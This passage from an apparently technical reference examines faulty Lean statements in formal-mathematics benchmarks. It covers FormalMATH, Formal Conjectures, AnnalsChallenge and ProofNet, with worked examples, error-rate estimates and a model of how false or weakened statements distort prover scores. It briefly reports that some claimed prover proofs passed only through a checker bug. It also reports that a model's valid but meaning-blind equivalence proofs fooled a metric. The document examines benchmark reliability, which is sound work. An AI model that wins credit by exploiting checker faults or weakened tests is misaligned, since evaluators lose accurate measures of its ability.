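The archived discussion, last updated on 28 February 2026, ends with this message. Neither Yu nor anyone else from the team had replied there.

The experts were at the level of International Mathematical Olympiad medallists, which is a qualification in mathematics but not in Lean. The check took 22 days and cost $6.89 per statement. The preservation rate implies that they rejected about 2,150 statements. If each statement, accepted or rejected, had one reader, each expert would have read about 640, or 29 a day. PutnamBench's makers took about 10 minutes to check a statement, and at that speed 29 would take about five hours. Two readers per statement would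 have doubled the load, so one seems more likely.

Myers's question about common errors matters most for faults that depend on Lean's conventions. An olympiad medallist would quickly notice a missing condition, but has no reason to expect that 3 − 5 is 0 in Lean's natural numbers. *Reasoning without Gold Standards (2026)* includes the kind of checklist that Myers had in mind, written for an AI judge. It contains a reminder of Lean's conventions for subtraction and division, and an instruction to look for values that a variable's type allows but the problem doesn't intend, especially 0 and 1.

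#### The fraction 1/2015

Yu and colleagues' own discussion of typical translation errors suggests that such a list would have helped. One of their examples asks for integers a, b and c such that 1/2015 = a/5 + b/13 + c/31, with a from 0 to 4 and b from 0 to 12. The task is to find a + b, which is 14. The model's translation, slightly shortened, is this:

```lean
{a b c : ℤ} (ha : 0 ≤ a ∧ a < 5) (hb : 0 ≤ b ∧ b < 13)
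(hc : 0 ≤ c ∧ c < 31) (h : 1 / 2015 = a / 5 + b / 13 + c / 31) : a + b = 14
```

The team points out that the model invented the condition `hc`, which wrongly excludes the solution a = 2, b = 12 and c = −41. The translation also has a worse fault, which the team does not mention. All the numbers are integers, so Lean rounds each quotient down. Under the given conditions every quotient is 0, and `h` reduces to 0 = 0. The values a = b = c = 0 then satisfy all the hypotheses, but a + b is 0, so the statement is false with or without `hc`.

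In another example, Yu and colleagues object that Euler's totient function, which counts the numbers up to n that share no factor with n, is undefined at 0. Mathlib defines it as 0 there, and the statement requires n to be positive anyway. These comments come from the paper and may not be the 12 experts' own, so they are indirect evidence about the human check. But they show that the people in charge of the check could overlook or misunderstand the conventions Myers asked about.

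The team's classification of errors in its pipeline is consistent with this. Wrong, missing or invented conditions account for 83.3% of the errors, and "domain errors" for only 1.7%. Either the models seldom chose the wrong number system or the reviewers seldom noticed when they did.

### 141 certified faults

The static checkers of Ammanamanchi and colleagues produced 3,250 findings in FormalMATH. Most were warnings about operations to which Lean assigns a default value:

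| Type of finding | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible division by zero | 1,127 |
| Subtraction on natural numbers | 582 |
| Division of whole numbers | 423 |
| Square roots, logarithms and similar functions outside their usual domain | 351 |
| Counterexamples | 55 |
| Other | 712 |

Some of the warnings are false alarms, but 141 of the findings are certified faults. If each concerns a different statement, at least 2.5% of the benchmark is faulty. The share may be higher, because the same checkers missed most of the faulty statements in ProofNet.

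The same count implies that the experts missed at least 6% of the faulty statements they read, assuming that their roughly 2,150 rejections were all justified and that the 141 faults are in different statements.

The checkers find counterexamples only by trying concrete values, so the 55 counterexamples show that the negation test missed some false statements with simple disproofs. FormalMATH has no declared axioms, so the other 86 certified faults are presumably contradictory hypotheses. The negation test could not have removed those statements, however strong the prover.

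FormalMATH-Lite, a selection of 425 problems for experiments that need more computation, has 6 certified faults, or 1.4%. With so few cases, the difference from 2.5% may be due to chance.

### Problem 5164: one missing number

Rute's example from the forum is problem 5164, also used earlier to illustrate subtraction in Lean. M is the set of numbers a² + 1 and N is the set of numbers b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive whole numbers. The statement to prove is that M is a proper subset of N.

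In ordinary arithmetic, choosing b = a + 2 proves that N contains every element of M, because (a + 2)² − 4(a + 2) + 5 = a² + 1.

The Lean version defines N by this condition:

```lean
{x : ℕ | ∃ b : ℕ, 0 < b ∧ x = b^2 - 4 * b + 5}
```

Lean subtracts before it adds 5, so the results differ for b = 1, 2 and 3:

| b | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b² − 4b + 5 in ordinary arithmetic | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
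| The same formula in Lean | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 |

The original proof still works for every a except 1. For a = 1, the proof needs the value 2 at b = 3, but Lean gives 5. The theorem is false only because 2 is in M but not in N.

The disproof is very short, since adding 5 to a natural number can never give 2. The negation test still missed it, perhaps because the prover had trouble with set notation. The AI judges and the expert also missed the error, although a reader who substituted b = 1 and remembered Lean's rule would have noticed it.

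Either using integers for a, b and x or writing `b^2 + 5 - 4 * b` would repair the statement. The second fix works because b² + 5 is always greater than 4b, so the subtraction is never cut off at zero.

### algebra_56552: a repair in two places

The statement `algebra_56552` is the vacuous example from the start of this reference. It assumes that for every n, the sum of a_d over all divisors d of n is 2ⁿ, and the goal is to prove that n divides a_n. At n = 0, the assumption becomes 0 = 1.

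The real theorem takes some thought to prove. The sequence begins 2, 2, 6, 12, and one way to prove the theorem is to count words. There are 2ⁿ words of length n in the letters 0 and 1. Each consists of one or more copies of exactly one word that is not itself a repetition of a shorter word, and the length d of that word divides n. So a_n is the number of words of length n that are not repetitions. Repeatedly moving the first letter of such a word to the end produces n different words of the same kind. The a_n words therefore fall into groups of n, so n divides a_n.

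Because the Lean version is vacuous, the negation test could never have removed it.

Adding the condition n > 0 to the hypothesis looks like a sufficient repair, but it turns the vacuous statement into a false one. The hypothesis then places no restriction on a₀, because 0 is not a divisor of any positive number. The conclusion still covers n = 0, where it says that 0 divides a₀. This holds only if a₀ is 0, so any sequence with a₀ = 1 and the right values elsewhere is a counterexample. A correct version needs the condition twice:

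```lean
(ha : ∀ n > 0, ∑ d ∈ n.divisors, a d = 2 ^ n) : ∀ n > 0, n ∣ a n
```

### A weakened statement among the paper's examples

Yu and colleagues print two statements as examples of what FormalMATH contains, and one of them is weaker than its source. It comes from HardMath, a collection of applied mathematics problems. The problem gives a complicated integral I(x) and asks for a formula that is accurate as x → ∞. The answer is √(65π/x)/10. In Lean, where `f` is the integral, the conclusion amounts to this:

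```lean
∀ ε > 0, ∃ x, ∀ y > x, |f y - √65 * √π * √(1 / y) / 10| < ε
```

This means that the difference between the integral and the formula tends to 0. But both tend to 0 separately, the integral because it contains an exponential factor that shrinks to 0 as x grows, everywhere except at a single point. Their difference would therefore tend to 0 with any other number in place of √65, and even with the formula replaced by 0. An approximation to a quantity that tends to 0 is accurate only if the ratio of the two tends to 1, which requires the right constant.

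The statement isn't trivial, because a prover still has to show that the integral tends to 0, but it no longer tests whether the answer is correct. Since the statement is neither false nor vacuous, no disproof or contradiction could expose the mistake, and someone has to notice that the Lean code measures the wrong kind of error.

The experts may have been least effective on problems like this one. The AI judges agreed unanimously on 4.63% of the HardMath statements, or at most 68 of the 1,466 problems. Of these, 67 reached the benchmark, so the negation test and the experts together seem to have removed at most one, compared with almost a third of the statements overall. That may be because the judges were stricter on HardMath, but the printed example shows that at least one weakened statement passed every check.

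### Rechecks and corrected versions

No full human recheck of FormalMATH appears to have been made public. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran their checkers on every statement, but they state that they do not claim to have found every fault or to have had people review every item. An and colleagues applied their ProofNet process to six other benchmarks. FormalMATH may be one of them, but the abstract of *Ground False* does not name the six.

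There is also little sign that the original team has released a corrected version. The Hugging Face page for *FormalMATH* (2025) describes the paper as the first version of a technical report. On the forum, Eric Wieser asked which version of Lean and Mathlib the dataset was for and whether the team would update it, and nobody answered that question either. *Live Lean Triathlon*, by the AI research group Project Numina, compares several benchmarks in a table and marks FormalMATH as not updated. That mark is weak evidence, because the table also marks PutnamBench as not updated, even though PutnamBench's maintainers have accepted dozens of corrections.

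Ammanamanchi and colleagues, who are not part of the FormalMATH team, offer corrected snapshots of the datasets they audited, along with their checkers. The snapshots are the closest thing to a corrected version of FormalMATH, but they can fix only the faults that the auditors found. A weakened statement like the HardMath example would probably still be there.

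## Formal Conjectures and AnnalsChallenge: statements from mathematical research

Formal Conjectures and AnnalsChallenge both take their Lean statements from current mathematical research, but their makers check them differently. Google DeepMind runs Formal Conjectures as an open repository, where anyone can submit new statements or corrections. By 2 October 2026 it held 3,604 statements, and its maintainers had accepted 511 corrections. A team based mainly at Imperial College London wrote the 50 statements in AnnalsChallenge by hand over ten months, reviewed them, and then had AI models audit them before release. The audit still found mistakes in the team's work on 11 of the 50.

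### How Formal Conjectures accepts and corrects statements

*Formal Conjectures* (Firsching, Lezeau et al., 2026) describes the repository, which opened in May 2025. Its largest source is the mathematician Thomas Bloom's website of problems posed by Paul Erdős. Open conjectures appear with `sorry` in place of a proof, often next to solved special cases.

Early contributors wrote everything by hand, but most recent submissions involve AI tools. Experts in both Lean and the relevant mathematics must review each submission before the maintainers accept it. Reviewers also use language models to compare it with the source, and run Google DeepMind's prover AlphaProof on it to look for faults.

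A wrong definition can spoil every statement that uses it, so the maintainers encourage contributors to prove small test statements about each new definition. One early definition was meant to describe polynomials whose coefficients are all odd:

```lean
-- before
∀ i : ℕ, Odd (f.coeff i)
-- after
∀ i ≤ f.natDegree, Odd (f.coeff i)
```

In Mathlib, a polynomial has a coefficient for every natural number i, and the coefficients above its degree are 0. Zero is even, so no polynomial satisfied the first version. Trying to prove that x + 1 has odd coefficients would have revealed the error.

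A definition of groups with polynomial growth had a similar fault. It required the number of elements reachable with n generators to be at most C·nᵈ for every n, including n = 0. With no generators, only the identity is reachable, so the count is 1, but C·0ᵈ is 0 unless d is 0. If d is 0, the bound is constant, and only finite groups satisfy it. The definition therefore excluded the integers, a standard example of a group with polynomial growth. The corrected version starts at n = 1.

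AlphaProof regularly tries to prove or disprove statements in the repository, and people inspect the results. According to Firsching and colleagues, these inspections mainly reveal faulty statements. Outsiders also find errors. On the repository's page, *Formal Conjectures*, the maintainers warn of subtle inaccuracies in statements without proofs and invite anyone to fix them.

Some corrections also change the English source. Erdős Problem 978 asked whether a polynomial f of degree k takes infinitely many values not divisible by the (k − 2)th power of any prime. Several attempts to formalize it showed that the question needed more conditions. For example, if 2ᵏ⁻² divides every value of f, the answer is no. The website now rules out such cases.

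### Why 511 corrections to 3,604 statements is not an error rate

The two figures come from *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues, 2026), which presents AnnalsChallenge. Their ratio is 14%, but this isn't the share of statements that are wrong, or even the share that were once wrong.

The 511 corrections do not correspond one to one with faulty statements. Firsching and colleagues link four separate corrections to Erdős Problem 128 alone, while a single correction to a definition can repair many statements. Like PutnamBench's 28 corrections, the total excludes undiscovered errors and includes errors already fixed. The count of 3,604 statements rises whenever someone adds one, and the added statement may not have been checked since its first review. If users searched harder for errors, the ratio of corrections to statements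 would rise while the statements improved.

The ratio also depends on whose counts are used. Firsching and colleagues classify 291 fixes, and in the revised version of their paper they count 7,559 statements, of which 2,752 are tests or basic facts about definitions. Dividing the fixes by all 7,559 statements would give about 4%.

Firsching and colleagues got a better estimate by rechecking 100 statements drawn at random from those not marked as open problems. They found 14 unfaithful ones and call this a lower bound. Seven had a small change in meaning that left the problem at least as hard, four were unprovable, and three were weaker than intended. The match with the 14% above is a coincidence.

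The sample had only 100 statements, so the true error rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 22% from sampling error alone. The sample also included 43 tests or basic facts about definitions. Nearly all statements of this kind in the repository have proofs, so few of them can be false. The error rate among research problems may therefore be higher than 14%, and the sample contained no open problems.

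### What the corrections fixed

| Cause of the fault | Fixes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Lean reads the syntax differently than intended | 9 | 3% |
| Lean's types or operations behave unexpectedly | 103 | 35% |
| The translation misrepresents a clear source | 140 | 48% |
| The source leaves a convention unstated | 23 | 8% |
| The problem changed as mathematicians repeated it | 15 | 5% |
| The source contains a mathematical error | 1 | under 1% |

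The first three causes are translation errors like those in the competition and textbook benchmarks, and they account for 87% of the fixes. The other 39 fixes involve the source. The true share of source faults may be larger, because comparing the Lean code with the English text doesn't reveal a fault that is in both.

Problem 58 in a list by the mathematician Ben Green asks whether two sets A and B of numbers from 1 to N, each with at least N⁰·⁴⁹ elements, always have a composite number among the sums a + b. Green meant this for large N but didn't say so, and the Lean version covered every N from 1. When N = 1, both sets must be {1}, and the only sum is 2, which is prime. The formal claim was therefore false for a reason unrelated to the problem.

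The one mathematical error was in Erdős Problem 728. Given positive numbers ε and C, the task is to find a and b, both greater than εn, such that a!·b! divides n!·(a + b − n)! and a + b is greater than n + C log n. As written, this has the trivial solution a = b = n for any ε below 1 and large n, because both products are then n!·n! and 2n is greater than n + C log n. The corrected version also requires a + b to be less than n + C′ log n, for a constant C′ greater than C, which excludes this solution for large n.

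### Erdős Problem 124: an easy proof of the easier question

In November 2025 Boris Alexeev ran Aristotle, a prover built by the company Harmonic, on the repository's statement of Erdős Problem 124, and it found a short proof. Nguyễn (2025) asked on the Lean forum, in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, whether the result was a big deal. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, replied that before everyone went crazy, somebody who knew the Erdős problems should confirm that the formal statement was right.

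The problem concerns a list of different whole numbers d, all at least 3, for which the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1. For example, the list 3, 4, 7 gives 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The question is whether every large enough integer is a sum of powers of the numbers in the list, with each power of each number used at most once.

The answer depends on whether 1, the zeroth power of every base, is allowed. If it is, there is a short proof, which starts by listing all the powers in increasing order, with one copy of 1 for each base. For 3, 4 and 7 the list begins 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27. Suppose the terms before some term x add up to S, and every integer from 0 to S is a sum of some of those terms. If x is at most S + 1, then including x extends the range to S + x without a gap. So it is enough to show that x never exceeds S + 1.

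For each base d, let D be its first power that does not come before x in the list, so D is at least x. The earlier powers of d are 1, d, d² and so on up to D/d, and their sum is

(D − 1)/(d − 1) ≥ (x − 1)/(d − 1).

Adding these sums over all the bases gives S ≥ x − 1, because the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1. This is the required inequality, so the powers produce every non-negative integer, not just the large ones.

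In 1996 Burr, Erdős, Graham and Li posed a harder question, which allows only the kth and higher powers, for some k ≥ 1. The argument fails without the zeroth powers. For 3, 4 and 7 with k = 1, the same calculation guarantees only S ≥ x − 4, so the sums could have gaps. The harder version must also assume that the bases have no common factor, since otherwise every sum would be a multiple of that factor.

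Bloom confirmed on the forum that Aristotle had proved a question that Erdős asked in two obscure problem collections from 1997. Bloom speculated that Erdős may have had the 1996 question in mind and miswritten it. The Lean statement had an extra hypothesis that nobody had intended, but Firsching and colleagues report that Aristotle's proof never used it, so the problem would have been just as easy with a perfect translation of the 1997 text. Ammanamanchi and colleagues therefore put too much of the blame on the translation when they describe the case as a misformalization, in which the Lean statement was weaker than what Erdős intended.

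The repository now has both versions. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124* lists the version that allows zeroth powers as solved by Alexeev using Aristotle, and states the 1996 version as a separate theorem.

### AnnalsChallenge: 50 theorems that Mathlib can state

The *Annals of Mathematics* is one of the leading journals in pure mathematics. Browning and colleagues read the 207 papers it had published from 2020 to mid-2026 and rated how hard it would be to write each main theorem in Lean. A level 1 theorem needs only definitions that Mathlib already has, while writing the definitions for a level 5 theorem would be a major research project.

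The team formalized 36 of the 40 theorems at level 1, 11 of the 37 at level 2, 3 of the 56 at level 3, and none of the 74 at levels 4 and 5. The ratings don't measure how hard the theorems are to prove. Some of the theorems about finite groups are easy to state, but their proofs rely on the classification of finite simple groups, whose own proof is more than ten thousand pages long.

The team used Mathlib's definitions wherever it could and added most of the missing ones to the library, whose reviewers checked them. Every statement then had a detailed review for missing hypotheses, wrong edge cases and misreadings of the paper. If a theorem's meaning was unclear, the team wrote to the mathematicians who had proved it. This took time, and Renaissance Philanthropy's *A Dataset of Modern Formalized Theorem Statements*, which announced the project's grant, had promised hundreds of statements.

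### The instructions for the AI auditors

The team audited each file three times, first with Claude Fable 5, then with GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, then with Claude Fable 5 again. Each time, the team gave the model the Lean file and a PDF of the paper, and told it that the Lean statement and the paper's statement should be equivalent. They asked the model to look for subtle errors in the theorem and in every definition it depends on. The model could test definitions on special cases, or try to prove or disprove special cases of the theorem.

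The team told the models not to formalize the paper's own proof, which would be a major project. A much simpler proof or a disproof would be "a wonderful outcome", because it would suggest that the statement was wrong. The models saved their suggested changes in a separate repository branch for people to review.

The audits found nothing of mathematical significance for 32 papers. For another 7, the published theorem was false because the paper had left out an assumption, mostly a trivial one. For the other 11, the audits found mistakes in the team's own formalizations, which the team fixed before the release.

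Specialists had written and reviewed the statements with unusual care, and 22% still had a mistake. The rate in the Formal Conjectures sample was lower, at 14%, but this doesn't show that Formal Conjectures is more accurate, because the samples differ. The 22% is for unpublished drafts of 50 statements, all of them research theorems, while nearly half of the Formal Conjectures sample consisted of tests and basic facts.

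Browning and colleagues do not say how many suggestions they rejected, so the share of false alarms is unknown, though it was high in the tests of AI reviewers described earlier. They also do not say which audit found which mistake. If the third audit was still finding new mistakes, a fourth might have found more. Nobody had reported another faulty statement by early October, less than two months after the release.

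### A theorem that fails for polynomials in no variables

One of the seven incomplete theorems is the central result of Brändén and Huh (2020), in *Lorentzian polynomials*. It concerns polynomials in n variables in which every term has the same degree d. For d = 2, the paper defines two sets of them by using the Hessian, the n × n table of second derivatives:

- A polynomial is *strictly Lorentzian* if all its coefficients are positive and its Hessian is nonsingular with exactly one positive eigenvalue.
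- A polynomial belongs to the set L if its coefficients are non-negative and its Hessian has at most one positive eigenvalue.

The theorem states that L is exactly the set of limits of strictly Lorentzian polynomials. The paper allows any non-negative integers n and d, including n = 0.

A polynomial in no variables is a constant, and the only constant that counts as having degree 2 is the zero polynomial, which has no terms. Its Hessian has no rows or columns, so it has no eigenvalues. It therefore satisfies the condition "at most one positive eigenvalue", and L contains only the zero polynomial. Because it doesn't have "exactly one positive eigenvalue", there are no strictly Lorentzian polynomials and no limits of them. The theorem is false in this case because it equates L, which has one element, with the empty set.

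The repaired version, which appears in Lean's *Lorentzian polynomials*, has one more hypothesis. `Ŀ n d` is the set of strictly Lorentzian polynomials, and `closure` adds their limits:

```lean
theorem theorem_2_25 (n d : ℕ) (hn : 0 < n) : closure (Ŀ n d) = L n d := by sorry
```

The repair is slightly stricter than necessary because it excludes the case n = 0 and d > 2, where the theorem holds. In this case, the paper defines both sets by conditions on the derivative with respect to each variable. With no variables, there are no conditions to check, so both sets contain only the zero polynomial.

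No mathematician would think less of the paper because of this case. But a faithful Lean translation of the theorem would be false, and a prover could disprove it in a few lines without addressing the theorem's main content.

The other omissions are similar. One theorem, about polynomials of degree n, is false for n = 2. Another bounds a positive quantity by a multiple of log ℓ, which is 0 when ℓ = 1. Human reviewers had already found errors in two other papers. One had "least" where it should have had "greatest", and the other omitted the requirement that its sets be measurable, which the team confirmed with the author.

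Missing conventions are harder to repair than missing edge cases, because a statement may have several reasonable readings. A "solution" of a differential equation can be a function that satisfies the equation at every point, or one of several kinds of weak solution, which satisfy it only in an averaged sense. Browning and colleagues found that the theorem and definitions in a paper don't always make clear which one is meant.

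### Theorems that Lean cannot state yet

Most of the 157 remaining *Annals* papers need definitions that Mathlib doesn't have. *The Annals Challenge*, on Buzzard's blog Xena, gives the Fukaya category of a symplectic manifold as an example. Missing definitions can also keep famous problems from being formalized. In the discussion of Problem 124, Buzzard pointed out that the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture equates two quantities attached to an elliptic curve, and that Mathlib had elliptic curves but neither quantity.

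Buzzard estimates that the *Annals* papers need about 1,000 more definitions. Commelin (2026), in *O(1000) definitions for Annals*, questioned the figure and would have guessed at least ten times as many.

These gaps affect which errors an audit can find. AnnalsChallenge covers 8 of the 13 combinatorics papers but none of the 16 on topological and Lie groups. Formal Conjectures is also mostly number theory and combinatorics. *OEIS Open* (2026), which uses conjectures from an encyclopedia of integer sequences, gives a reason to expect fewer errors in such areas, because the statements mainly involve integers and elementary operations rather than long chains of definitions. Avoiding those chains removes only one source of error, since many faults in the older benchmarks came from subtracting or dividing whole numbers. But it suggests that error rates could be higher in the fields that nobody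 can formalize yet.

### Open problems have no proof to check against

Every theorem in AnnalsChallenge has a published proof that people or AI systems can try to translate into Lean. The team released the statements in August 2026 on lean-eval, a public leaderboard. Lean's reviewers check new problems before adding them to later releases of the leaderboard. By 2 October, participants had submitted accepted proofs of 40 of the 50 statements, so those 40 are not false.

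Formal Conjectures has 1,642 open statements, which have no known proof or disproof. When a prover succeeds on one, the result may be a mathematical discovery or may come from an error in the formal statement, so the maintainers inspect every such result by hand.

Sometimes the answer is unknown, so the statement needs a placeholder for it, as in PutnamBench. A placeholder with no fixed type can make the question ambiguous. If the statement is `1 / 2 * 2 = sorry`, a solver can correctly fill in either the rational number 1 or the natural number 0, because the answer's type determines which number system Lean uses. The maintainers now put the answer in a separate definition that fixes its type in advance.

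The best available test of a formalized conjecture is to prove easier statements that use the same definitions. If a prover disproves a special case that mathematicians have already proved, one of the definitions is probably wrong. This test cannot reveal a condition missing from the conjecture itself. Even among the repository's 2,923 solved research statements, 1,689 have no known formal proof that could serve as a check.

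## How faulty statements change reported scores

False statements lower a prover's score, and weakened statements usually raise it. A benchmark with both can therefore give a score that is too high, too low or correct by accident, depending on the prover as well as the benchmark. The published experiments are small, but simple arithmetic shows how large the effects can be.

### A model of the score

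Suppose that a share u of a benchmark's statements is false and a share w is weakened. A prover solves none of the false statements, a fraction q of the weakened ones and a fraction p of the rest. Its score is

score = (1 − u − w)p + wq

Researchers want to know p, the success rate on faithful statements. Subtracting p from the score gives the error:

error = w(q − p) − up

The term w(q − p) is the extra credit from weakened statements, and the term up is the credit lost on statements that are impossible to prove. The table applies the formula to three hypothetical provers on a benchmark with 10% false and 10% weakened statements.

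| Prover | Success on faithful statements (p) | Success on weakened statements (q) | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 20% | 60% | 22% |
| Medium | 40% | 80% | 40% |
| Strong | 90% | 100% | 82% |

On a benchmark where a fifth of the statements are faulty, the medium prover's score is exactly right, but the strong prover's score is 8 points too low.

The two errors can't always cancel, because q can't exceed 100%. When p is greater than w/(u + w), the score is too low however easy the weakened statements are. With equal shares of false and weakened statements, this happens when p passes 50%. False statements therefore lower the score by more as provers improve.

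The model is rough. Vacuous statements behave like weakened ones with q close to 100%, and a strengthened statement that is still true may be harder than its source. The model also assumes that the faulty statements would be of average difficulty if repaired.

Kimina-Prover's low score on FormalMATH, 16.46%, corresponds to about 915 of the benchmark's 5,560 statements. Of the 141 statements certified as faulty, 86 presumably have contradictory hypotheses. If Kimina-Prover proved all 86, they made up 9% of its successes, and leaving out all 141 faulty statements would reduce its score to 829 of 5,419, or 15.3%. This covers only the certified faults, so weakened statements could have raised the score further.

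### ProofNet's ceiling

The later ProofNet audit found that 104 of 367 statements were false. If proofs are checked correctly, a prover can solve at most the other 263 (71.7%), no matter how many attempts it gets. A prover that scored 65% would have solved at least 91% of the provable statements.

Prover papers usually report results on the test set of 186 statements, but the audit's totals do not show how many of those statements are false. If the false statements are spread evenly, about 53 are in the test set, which leaves about 133 that a prover could solve.

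A score well above the ceiling would suggest that the prover attempted corrected statements or that the checking software had a fault. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found that at least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, one on miniF2F and two on PutnamBench, relied on such a fault, the `apply?` bug described earlier.

When a prover's score is close to 100%, a few false statements can account for most of its apparent failures. Li and colleagues' system proved 90 of the 100 statements in FATE-X and disproved 6 of the other 10. At most 94 statements were therefore provable, and the system proved at least 95.7% of those. PutnamBench no longer has this problem, since a prover has solved every statement in its current Lean version.

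In a forum discussion (Poiroux and Rute, 2024), Jason Rute suggested that provers should have been asked to prove or disprove each theorem. This would remove the limit that false statements put on scores, and Li and colleagues' system would then have scored 96 out of 100 on FATE-X. But disproving a faulty statement can be much easier than solving the source problem, as with FormalMATH's problem 5164. A prover would get full credit for such a disproof, so false statements would raise its score instead of lowering it.

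### Twenty repaired statements

Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested the effect of false statements directly. They chose 20 statements from four benchmarks, corrected by hand the fault their tools had certified in each statement, and ran two small provers on the original and corrected versions.

| Prover | Original statements solved | Corrected statements solved |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 0 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
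| Kimina-Prover-8B | 0 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

Both provers scored zero on the 20 original statements because all 20 were unprovable, so those scores don't measure the provers' ability. The scores on the corrected statements do, but 20 statements are too few to measure it well. One prover solved 3 and the other 2, which are compatible with true success rates of about 3% to 38% and about 1% to 32%, respectively.

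The sample was not random either. The tools mostly find faults that can be exposed with small numbers or routine algebra, so the 20 problems may be easier or harder than other false statements. The paper's description of the test also doesn't give the number of attempts per problem, which can change a prover's success rate considerably.

Still, the test confirms that even a small prover can solve some of the falsely stated problems when they are stated correctly. The loss from false statements equals the share of statements that are false multiplied by the prover's solve rate on faithful statements. If a prover solves 15% of faithful statements, ProofNet's false statements lower its score by about 4 points. The 16 unprovable problems that Ospanov and colleagues counted in miniF2F would lower it by only half a point. For a prover that solves 90%, the losses would be about 25 points on ProofNet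 and 3 on miniF2F.

### From ProofNet to ProofNet#

Ammanamanchi and colleagues also report the opposite effect. When they replaced the weakened ProofNet statements with the corrected versions in ProofNet#, pass rates fell for the provers they tested. They give no figures for this comparison.

Lower scores on the repaired statements are to be expected. The exercise on groups of order 312, for example, is trivial as originally stated but not after repair. If the comparison covered only statements that errors had weakened, the result mainly confirms that the originals were easier.

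The result would be more informative if it covered the whole benchmark. ProofNet# also repairs false statements, which should raise scores, so an overall drop would mean that weakened statements had raised the original scores more than false ones had lowered them. According to the model, such a drop is most likely for weak provers.

Repairing faulty statements could lower one prover's score and raise another's. Suppose, based on the later audit, that 28% of the original statements are false and 27% are weakened, and that someone repairs all of them. A prover with p = 15% and q = 50% would drop from 20% to 15%. A prover with p = 90% and q = 100% would rise from about 68% to 90%. This example exaggerates the effect of weakened statements, because the 27% includes every statement that was unfaithful but not false, and some of those are probably strengthened. But it shows why a drop in one prover's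 score does not mean that the original benchmark was too easy for all provers.

### When the reference formalization is wrong

When a benchmark is used to test autoformalization, its formal statements are the references that translations are compared with. A faulty reference therefore matches a translation that makes the same mistake but not a correct one.

BEq is one metric researchers use for this comparison. *SemantEq* explains that BEq tries to prove each statement using the other as a known theorem, first with Lean's library search and then with a language model limited to eleven proof commands. BEq+ uses fixed sequences of commands instead of the language model.

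In the exercise on groups of order 312, a correct translation requires p to be a prime that divides 312, but the faulty reference allows any p. The correct translation therefore implies the reference, but it doesn't follow directly from the reference, which might be true only because p = 1 works. So BEq+ would probably reject the correct translation. It would accept a translation that omits both conditions on p, because that translation is identical to the reference.

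#### Caps and smaller gaps

An and colleagues conclude in *Ground False* that faulty references make the differences between models look smaller, because they cap the score a good model can reach and because models that happen to make the same mistake receive credit. The abstract doesn't give the size of these effects, but the ProofNet counts allow a rough estimate.

Only 163 of the 367 references were faithful. If a metric recognized equivalent statements perfectly, a model that translated every exercise correctly would score 44%. Using its process, the team found that the share of unfaithful references in six other benchmarks ranged from 4.8% to 60.0%, so such a model would score between 40% and about 95% on them under the same metric.

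Suppose that one model translates 90% of the exercises correctly and another translates 50%. With a cap of 44%, they would score about 40% and 22%, so the gap shrinks from 40 points to 18. If the better model also repeats the reference's mistake for 5% of the faulty references and the weaker model does so for 15%, the scores become about 42% and 30%, a gap of 12 points. The rates of 5% and 15% are invented, but a weaker model could well make more of the common mistakes, such as omitting the hypothesis that p is prime.

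A model that has memorized the references would get even more credit for reproducing their mistakes. Its score could exceed the cap, which would indicate memorization rather than better translation.

#### Errors in the metrics themselves

Equivalence metrics also reject many correct translations, which narrows the gaps between models even when the references are good. Poiroux and colleagues compared human judgments with BEq+ on the ProofNet# test set. For the results below, each model wrote 50 translations per exercise. Lean discarded those that did not compile, and a program chose the one most similar to the others.

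| Model | Correct according to people | Accepted by BEq+ |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 45.1% | 23.4% |
| Llemma 7B | 29.3% | 17.9% |
| Llemma 34B | 28.3% | 14.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 12.0% | 9.2% |

The gap between the best and worst of the four models was 33 points when people judged accuracy but only 14 under BEq+, though the models ranked in the same order. Across 65 combinations of models and methods, BEq+ scores had a correlation of 0.974 with human-judged accuracy. On the corrected benchmark, BEq+ was therefore much better at ranking models than at estimating their accuracy.

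BEq+ also accepts a few wrong translations. In one example, the reference statement is that if an integer a divides an integer b in the Gaussian integers (numbers x + yi, where x and y are integers), then a also divides b in the ordinary integers. The translation is only the trivial statement that if a divides b, then a divides b. BEq+ treats the two as equivalent because Lean's simplification command can prove each statement from the other.

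Better provers can make this problem worse. *SemantEq* tested GPT 5.6 Sol on 104 pairs of statements that the team had judged non-equivalent. With two of the four prompts, the model proved that each statement implies the other for 43 and 45 of the pairs. The proofs were valid, but any two true statements imply each other, even if they have different meanings. The team built a program that checks whether each proof turns one statement into the other. It rejected all 104 pairs and, with the best prompt, accepted 81.1% of 407 equivalent pairs.

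This makes the comparison more reliable but does not address errors in the reference. *SemantEq* acknowledges that a translation copying the reference's mistake still passes.

The *SemantEq* team changed the labels of 102 of the 471 pairs (22%) that people had originally labeled as correct translations of the English. These changes give an idea of how often a translation is faithful to the English but not equivalent to the reference. In some cases, the translation may have been wrong and the first reviewers missed it. In others, the reference may have been wrong, so that even a perfect comparison with it would reject a correct translation. The totals do not separate these cases, so 22% is only an upper limit on how often the second occurred.

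### Which release a score refers to

Readers can't correct a published score for these effects unless they know which version of the statements the prover attempted. Recent prover papers often leave this unclear for ProofNet. *OProver* (2026) describes its test set as 186 undergraduate-level theorems in Lean 4 but cites the original 2023 paper, which released the statements in Lean 3. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) reports results on the ProofNet test set with up to 32 attempts per statement and cites the same paper. *Reviving DSP for Advanced Theorem Proving in the Era of Reasoning Models* (2025) says it used "the Lean 4 version", although several Lean 4 versions existed by then.

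The number of problems does not show whether a paper used ProofNet or ProofNet#, because both test sets have 186. The number is more useful for PutnamBench, which has grown over time. *Reviving DSP* reports that PutnamBench had 644 Lean problems at the time of the paper's experiments and 658 later, so a reader can estimate when the paper's copy of the benchmark dates from.

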